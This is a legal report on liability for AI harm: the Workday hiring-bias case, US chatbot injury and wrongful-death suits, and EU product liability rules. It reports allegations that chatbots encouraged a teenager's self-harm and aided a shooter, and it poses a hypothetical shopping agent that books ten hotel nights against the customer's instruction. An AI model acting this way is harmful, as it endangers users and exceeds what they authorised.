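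The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed because federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. A vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

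The ruling depends on how much of the decision the software makes. A program that filters out applicants who lack a licence the employer asked for is only applying the employer's criterion. A model that learns on its own to count career gaps against applicants is taking part in the decision, so the vendor of the hiring tool would probably be an agent. Lin explained the need for the rule with a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not intend to discriminate, and without agent liability nobody would be liable.

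Rulings in 2026 increased Workday's legal exposure. In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, which Bussing considers long settled in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal early. She had also let claims under California law proceed in June, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants don't have to prove first that Workday's customers broke the law. Applicants from other states can also rely on it, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

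According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), the June order also let one applicant continue with a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. At this stage judges assume the allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

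Proving it will be difficult. In May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data as privileged, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday did not lose the privilege by advertising that it tests for bias. It also did not have to produce its customers' applicant records, because it has no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them. A buyer who wants usable evidence should therefore ask for an audit commissioned for customers rather than accept a vendor's assurance that its lawyers have seen good results.

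The case is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. The court provisionally approved a group claim over age in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data do not include it. If so, nobody has yet calculated an impact ratio for the age claim, which has the most people behind it.

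Workday also points out that applicants report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But nearly everyone who joins such a suit has been rejected or ignored, so their accounts cannot show whether the features changed anyone's chances. Comparing selection rates with the features on and off, for similar jobs and applicants, would be far more informative, but it requires the employers' records.

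Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to let the applicants proceed together, they can still sue individually, but each would have to pay for statistical evidence from employers across the country in a dispute over a few lost jobs.

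## Claiming compensation for AI harm in the United States

Rejected job applicants can rely on discrimination law, but people physically injured by an AI system, and the families of those who die, mostly depend on negligence and product liability law, which state courts developed long before chatbots existed. As of early December 2026, no US appeals court or jury appears to have decided whether a developer is liable when a chatbot harms a user. Lawyers must rely on a few trial-court rulings, one large verdict about a driver-assistance system, and older cases about books, games and apps.

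Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot, which a software company built on a large developer's general-purpose model. A patient asks how to stop taking an anti-seizure drug. The chatbot suggests a schedule that lowers the dose far too quickly, and the patient has a seizure and breaks an arm.

### What courts have decided so far

A complaint contains only allegations. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. At summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for one side. A verdict is a jury's decision on disputed facts. Only an appeals court's ruling binds other courts, and it binds only those below it.

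| Case | Court | Stage reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal trial court, Florida | Ruling on motions to dismiss, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 | Most claims could proceed; nobody tested the facts |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | State trial court, Georgia | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI defeated a defamation claim |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Federal trial court, Florida | Jury verdict, August 2025 | Tesla 33% at fault; about $243 million |
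| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related cases | State trial court, California | Coordinated in February 2026 | Allegations only |
| Florida's action against OpenAI | State trial court, Florida | Filed in June 2026 | Allegations only |

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* has had the most influence on chatbot suits. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to role-playing chatbots on the Character.AI app and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one. His mother sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to proceed.

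*The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling. A settlement is a contract to end a dispute, usually for money and without an admission of fault. No court decides who was right, so the next claimant has no judgment to cite. Other judges may find the 2025 order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, adds that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Companies also have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the first appeals may come from claimants with weaker facts.

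The parents of Adam Raine brought the best-known suit against OpenAI. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that their 16-year-old son began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and that it encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him how to do so before he died by suicide in April 2025. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discussed eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

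Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes an 83-page complaint alleging that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another state suit that month, by Texas.

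The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. A state seeking penalties for misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot injured a particular person, so these cases may succeed where an injured user's claim would fail. They could also produce large penalties without compensating any victims.

Several rulings in claimants' favor have decided only procedure or temporary protection, not whether OpenAI is liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers the suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge refused to pause the suit because a parallel state case might not resolve every issue. The same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), another judge ordered OpenAI to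 keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May.

### Choosing a defendant

The patient can't sue the chatbot, because only people and organisations can be defendants. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion under the federal hacking law in the summer of 2026. According to Techdirt, a technology law blog, the court ruled that a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer. A court must still decide which person did the accessing.

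The company that makes and sells the application is the safest defendant to sue, and the law is fairly settled if the chatbot counts as a product. The pharmacy is also a plausible defendant, because it may count as a seller in the chain of commerce and may have been careless in offering medical advice without a pharmacist's supervision.

Claims against the model's developer are largely untested. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. In *Garcia*, Google had not released the app, but the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida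 held that this was enough to proceed. Alleging only that the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public would not have been enough.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the ruling could make any developer offering a model for others to build on strictly liable for whatever they build, which would push developers to keep their models to themselves. But the allegations against Google were unusually specific, and included that Google employees had left to found Character AI and later returned. The pharmacy's patient would have a harder time against a developer that sold the software company the same access as everyone else, and would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

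*Garcia* also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. The mother relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of its chatbot technology. The case settled before a jury could hear any evidence that Google or the app's maker had fixed those problems.

Executives are harder to sue than their companies. The founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. The judge gave the mother 90 days to gather evidence that they had controlled and misused the company so much that it had no real existence separate from them. Florida and Texas are now suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

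The right to sue also has limits. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. The claims did not involve AI, but the decision is discouraging for schools or insurers that want to recover the indirect costs of injuries to others.

### Is a chatbot a product?

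Strict liability usually applies only to products, and the classic examples are things like cars, water heaters and chairs. State courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. If a court decides that it doesn't, the claimant has to prove carelessness instead.

Courts have generally not treated information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. A medication schedule from a chatbot resembles the encyclopedia because it consists of words, but it also resembles the charts because the patient uses it as a tool for a specific technical task.

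In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and characters that stuttered or paused as if they were human. She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida state court treated a ride-hailing app as a product after a pedestrian claimed that the app distracted the driver who hit him.

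Goldman's blog calls the distinction between an app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates. The objection is sound for many chatbot claims. A patient injured by a single chatbot message could complain about its content, because the schedule was wrong, or about the chatbot's design, because it answers dosage questions without referring the patient to a pharmacist. A careful lawyer will plead the design complaint. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court focused on how the system worked, including its default settings and missing safeguards, rather than on how expressive individual messages were.

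The issue did not arise in *Benavides*, because a car is plainly a product. Congress could also settle it. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

### Showing a defect

The tests for a defective design are well established, but nobody has applied them to a chatbot at trial. One test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The other is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, which often depends on whether a safer alternative was practical.

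Consumer expectations are hard to establish for a technology this new. Some patients would expect a pharmacy's chatbot to be as reliable as a leaflet, while others would assume that it makes mistakes. A safer alternative is easier to demonstrate. The patient's expert could add a rule that refers tapering questions to a pharmacist, rerun the conversation 100 times with and without the rule, and count the dangerous answers. The company could reply that the rule would also block thousands of harmless questions, and the jury would have to weigh that drawback against the reduction in dangerous answers.

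A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Sewell's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. The court accepted this as sufficient at the first stage, without requiring her to show that she habitually read warnings. At trial, however, a claimant who ignored the warnings provided will usually lose on this point.

### What would a careful developer have done?

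A negligence claim does not depend on whether the chatbot is a product, but the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Conway found no authority for the mother's theory that the company's control over the app created a special relationship with Sewell like the one between a hospital and a patient in its custody. She still found a duty, because Florida law imposes one on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it.

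A woman whose husband died in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Much may depend on what he typed, since a vague question about guns would give OpenAI far less warning than a detailed plan.

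Immature standards cause the most trouble when a claimant has to prove a breach of the duty. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice in five of 1,000 test conversations about medication. The jury has no accepted practice to use in deciding whether a careful company would have released it. The patient's expert can point to a competitor that blocks such questions, and the company's expert can point to three that don't. In the ladder example at the start of this report, a workplace safety rule would have settled much of the argument.

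Courts can judge negligence without an industry practice to refer to. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose the chatbot has 500,000 conversations a year about medication, and each serious injury that results costs $100,000 on average. Having pharmacists check the risky conversations would cost $200,000 and prevent half of these injuries.

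- If one conversation in 50,000 leads to an injury, there are ten injuries a year. The checks prevent $500,000 of harm, so leaving them out is careless.
- If the rate is one in 500,000, there is one injury a year. The checks prevent $50,000 of harm, so leaving them out is reasonable.

The outcome of the case could therefore depend entirely on the injury rate, which the field has no agreed method of measuring. Test conversations may not resemble real ones, and most injured users never report their injuries to the company.

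Because claimants bear the burden of proof, this uncertainty mainly hurts them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the Georgia court counted OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent. But effort is a lenient test, because a company can work hard on a problem and still release the product too early. Uncertainty can also hurt developers. A jury that has just heard about a child's death and has no benchmark to consult may decide that the company should have installed almost any safeguard it left out.

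Claimants can partly avoid the problem by alleging negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness, but this works only where a legislature has already written a specific enough rule. The judge in *Garcia* allowed such a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child, but noted that neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation could qualify. Four of the eight California cases described in the coordination motion also allege negligence per se.

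### How far a voluntary standard helps

Following a voluntary standard is evidence of reasonable care but does not guarantee a successful defence. Even a practice that the whole industry follows may be too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most tugs did not carry them.

The value of the evidence depends on how closely the standard addresses the accident. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a claim to follow NIST's framework would show that anyone had tested advice about anti-seizure drugs. Compliance with a standard that required a specific test of medical answers, with a maximum error rate, would be much more persuasive.

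Standards matter less under strict liability, where diligence is no defence, but they can still help to show that a design was reasonably safe.

A published commitment can also count against the company that made it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If the software company promised that a pharmacist would review every new version and then skipped the review, the jury could use that promise as the benchmark that the industry had failed to provide. Companies therefore have a reason to promise carefully, but having no written procedure would look even worse than breaking a promise.

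### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without a defect in the defendant's product or the defendant's carelessness, and that the link is close enough for the law to recognise. These principles are settled, but no court has yet weighed the evidence in a chatbot injury case, so their application to conversations is untested.

The pharmacy's patient has a fairly direct claim, since the patient followed the chatbot's schedule and had a seizure soon afterwards. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a similar real suit. A claim over a delayed diagnosis is harder to prove. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He will probably have to show that he would otherwise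 have seen a doctor, and that the doctor could have prevented the embolism.

Suicide cases are even harder, because courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of responsibility, and because defendants can usually point to other possible causes. Sewell's therapist, for example, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used the app. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, seems to have anticipated this defence. It stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That removes some alternative explanations but does not prove that AI caused his death.

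Chat logs are unusually good evidence of the exchange between the user and the system, but they can't show what the user would have done after a different reply. Experts could replay the conversation on a safer version of the model to learn what it would have answered, if the developer has kept the original version.

*Benavides* shows how a jury can deal with several causes. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and looked down. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not suited to and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver, who had also been pressing the accelerator.

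On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

The verdict shows that a user's obvious mistake does not necessarily protect the manufacturer. It is a weaker guide to chatbot cases, because the jury could compare a physical system with what Tesla had told drivers about it, and nobody could argue that steering was a form of speech. A jury's verdict also sets no legal precedent, although lawyers will use the amount awarded in settlement negotiations.

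### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a dangerous medication schedule on a pharmacy's discussion board, the pharmacy is generally not liable for it. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create or develop.

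The argument against protecting chatbots from liability is that nobody else wrote their text. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates the challenged content, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. A chatbot's maker could reply that the chatbot merely remixes other people's words. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail if the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it.

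Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues the opposite, citing cases in which courts protected automated recommendations and notifications because the systems treated all content alike. The analogy would be reasonable for a chatbot that quotes a web page accurately, but it is much less convincing for the medication schedule, because the posts in those cases had human authors whom a victim could at least try to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, warns that immunity for defamatory AI output would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone".

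No appeals court appears to have resolved whether Section 230 protects developers from claims over chatbot injuries. Stan writes that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but the ruling in *Garcia* dealt with product law and free speech and does not analyse the statute. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*. Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company preferred to win on ordinary defamation rules rather than risk an unfavourable precedent. Where AI tools shape content on a platform, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) cites *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta* as signs that judges are reluctant to grant immunity before seeing the evidence. For now, a developer would be unwise to depend on Section 230 immunity.

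### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment restricts damages claims as well as censorship, because a large award can silence a speaker as effectively as a ban. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the amendment protected their users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let them assert that right on their users' behalf, as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

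Conway reasoned that speech communicates someone's ideas. She drew on a non-binding 2024 concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who distinguished between an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message and an AI system that makes such judgements itself. When the AI system makes the judgement, it is less clear that any human being has chosen to express anything.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and Goldman's blog both argue that she was wrong. Goldman's blog argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the question is who is speaking. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warns that, without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. The same article compares chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011.

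That danger is a good reason to give chatbot output some protection, but not to exempt developers from liability for injuries. People can sue for defamation, which consists entirely of speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A chatbot developer would make no such concession, so the widow in the Florida State University case cannot rely on *Rice* alone. She argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

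Claims about design are more likely to survive this defence than claims about particular sentences, although critics think the First Amendment protects design too. Goldman's blog argued in 2025 that the lack of an age check could never be a defect, because the Constitution bars the government from requiring one online. Weeks after the *Garcia* ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. That decision makes the blog's absolute claim hard to defend, though it does not settle what a chatbot company must do.

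## Claiming compensation for AI harm in the European Union

US courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defective software, including AI. It replaces a directive from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market from that date, so no court can have applied it yet.

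The directive does much more for people who suffer physical harm than for people who lose money or a job. Suppose three people are harmed in 2027. A robot mower that uses an AI camera system to avoid people cuts a gardener's hand. A hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. An AI shopping agent books ten non-refundable hotel nights for €1,200 after a customer told it to book one for €120.

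| Harm | Does the directive cover it? | Where else the person can turn |
|---|---|---|
| The mower injures the gardener | Yes | National negligence law |
| The hiring tool rejects the applicant | No | Equality law, data protection law, national negligence law |
| The agent overspends the customer's money | No | The contract with the agent's supplier, or the hotel |

### Which products and losses count

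The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles, adds that it makes no difference whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free services are also covered if the supplier acts commercially, for instance by taking personal data in exchange. Open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

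Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. How this applies to chatbots is debatable. The maker of the pharmacy chatbot in the previous section could argue that a wrong medication schedule is only information. The patient's better reply is that the software produced the schedule, and software that gives dangerous instructions is unsafe.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. They can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. National law decides whether claimants can get compensation for pain and suffering, but it cannot cap the manufacturer's liability.

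The new rules apply to products first supplied, or first used commercially, in the EU after 8 December 2026. If the gardener's mower went on sale in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply even if it injured her in 2030. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected it in May 2026.

Software is less straightforward because a company may change the same service for years. Under the preamble, an update or continuous learning that substantially modifies a system counts as a new release. Where product safety law does not define "substantially", the change must affect the system's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and alter or increase the danger. An assistant from 2025 that gains the ability to control household machinery in 2027 would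 probably qualify, while a routine bug fix would not.

### Whom the gardener can sue

Suppose a Chinese company makes the mower, a Dutch firm supplies its camera software, and a German company imports it. The gardener can claim against the manufacturer and, because the manufacturer is outside the EU, against the importer too. She can also claim against the Dutch firm if its defective software made the mower defective. Each is liable for the full amount, so she can collect from whichever is easiest to reach and leave them to divide the cost.

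The shop is liable only if she cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking. A company that sells the mower under its own brand counts as its manufacturer. A dealer also counts as the manufacturer if it resells the mower after substantially modifying it without the original manufacturer's consent, for example by installing different navigation software.

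These rules give claimants a clearer way to claim against the developer of a general-purpose model than US law does, because a model built into a product can count as a component. The developer still has a defence if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions to the developer.

### Products that learn or change after sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable carelessness by users and the product's ability to keep learning. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if the AI learned it by itself.

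Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The directive does not require it to supply them, but a manufacturer that stops risks liability. If the gardener carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, the court may reduce her compensation.

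Suppose the mower failed to recognise a kneeling person in 2 of 1,000 test runs when the gardener bought it, and in 30 of 1,000 after an update in May. That comparison alone does not prove a defect, because a product is not defective just because a better version exists. She has to argue that a machine with blades should not fail to recognise a kneeling person 3% of the time, and most judges would probably agree. A rate of 4 in 1,000 would be much harder to judge without a standard that sets an acceptable figure.

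### Getting evidence from the manufacturer

The gardener doesn't have those test results, and she still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Under the preamble, the evidence can include new documents compiled from existing records, such as a table of test failures for each software version.

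Disclosure on this scale is new in countries where the parties to a lawsuit traditionally share little. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, warns companies that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A manufacturer that relies on its own legal department to keep test results confidential may therefore have less success than Workday did in California.

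If the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, the court must presume that the mower was defective. It must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- The mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A missing log counts if the law required the product to keep one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or foreseeable use.

After a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically follow from it.

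A further presumption applies in complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is *likely*, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant can rely on the presumption without explaining how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

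The gardener's figures show what "likely" could mean. If the tests resemble real gardens, about 28 of every 30 misses after the update would not have happened before it, so the chance that the update caused her accident is roughly 93%. If the mower had missed 20 people in 1,000 before the update, the chance would be only a third, and she would do better to argue that the mower was defective from the start.

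The presumption about broken safety rules will be less useful for AI at first. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would be natural rules to cite, but they do not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028. Until then, claimants must rely on other safety law. Breaking a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the state-of-the-art or development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The court looks at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. The preamble refers to knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which suggests that a company still sending updates must keep up with new research.

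AI developers may argue that nobody can predict every output of a neural network. This defence should fail for the mower, because engineers know that camera systems sometimes miss people and can test for it, even if they cannot predict each miss. It is more plausible for a new kind of failure that no existing test would reveal, so immature testing methods can help defendants.

Member states may abolish or restrict the defence under certain conditions. A comparison by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries whose laws or drafts keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft omits it, so a claimant could win a case in Finland that would fail on the same facts in Germany.

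### Which countries have transposed the directive

At least five of the 27 member states have passed the necessary laws. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and eastern Europe, confirms that Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia have done so, and Reed Smith adds Lithuania. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed. The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

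| Latest known stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft or bill pending in November 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only by August 2026 | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress by August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

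Some countries in the last three rows have probably made progress since August. The delays matter because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. A gardener in a country that is late might have to rely on the old rules. Bulgaria plans to avoid this by applying its law retroactively to products launched after 8 December.

National laws will also differ in detail, although the directive mostly forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would let more claimants use the presumption for complex cases. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

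### The applicant and the customer

If the hiring tool disadvantaged the applicant because of sex, age or another protected trait, the applicant can bring a claim against the employer under equality law. Equality law does not help if the tool merely misread a CV. The applicant could then claim for any breach of data protection law, since the directive leaves such claims intact, or sue the vendor for negligence under national law.

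A negligence claim would be difficult for the applicant. A court would want proof that the vendor was careless and that the mistake cost the applicant the job. If five equally good candidates were competing for one post, the applicant would have had only about a 20% chance even with a correct recommendation. Some countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. If the rejection caused diagnosed depression, the directive covers that kind of harm, but the applicant would still have to show that the tool was unsafe, not merely inaccurate.

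To reclaim the lost €1,080, the customer should start with the contract for the shopping agent. If the supplier promised that the agent would respect a spending limit or ask before paying, the customer may have a claim for breach. National law also determines whether the booking binds the customer. The directive would help only if the agent had caused a different sort of damage, such as wiping the customer's holiday photos. The supplier might then owe the cost of restoring them, unless the customer could recover them for free.

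### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims in which the injured person has to prove fault. According to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*, its two main tools would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage and presume a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it.

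Under the presumption, a claimant would first have had to establish that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed only that the breach did influence the output.

Hiring tools are high-risk, so the rejected applicant could have asked for the vendor's test records. If the records showed that the vendor had skipped a required check on unusual CV formats, the court could have presumed that the omission caused the misreading. The applicant would still have needed a national law that compensates people for a lost job opportunity, because the proposal did not expand the kinds of loss people can claim for. The customer would have gained less from the proposal, since shopping agents are not normally high-risk.

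The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive in its 2025 work programme. According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers and said it would consider another approach. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Parliament was divided, and in May 2025 its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

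The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). Two months later, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

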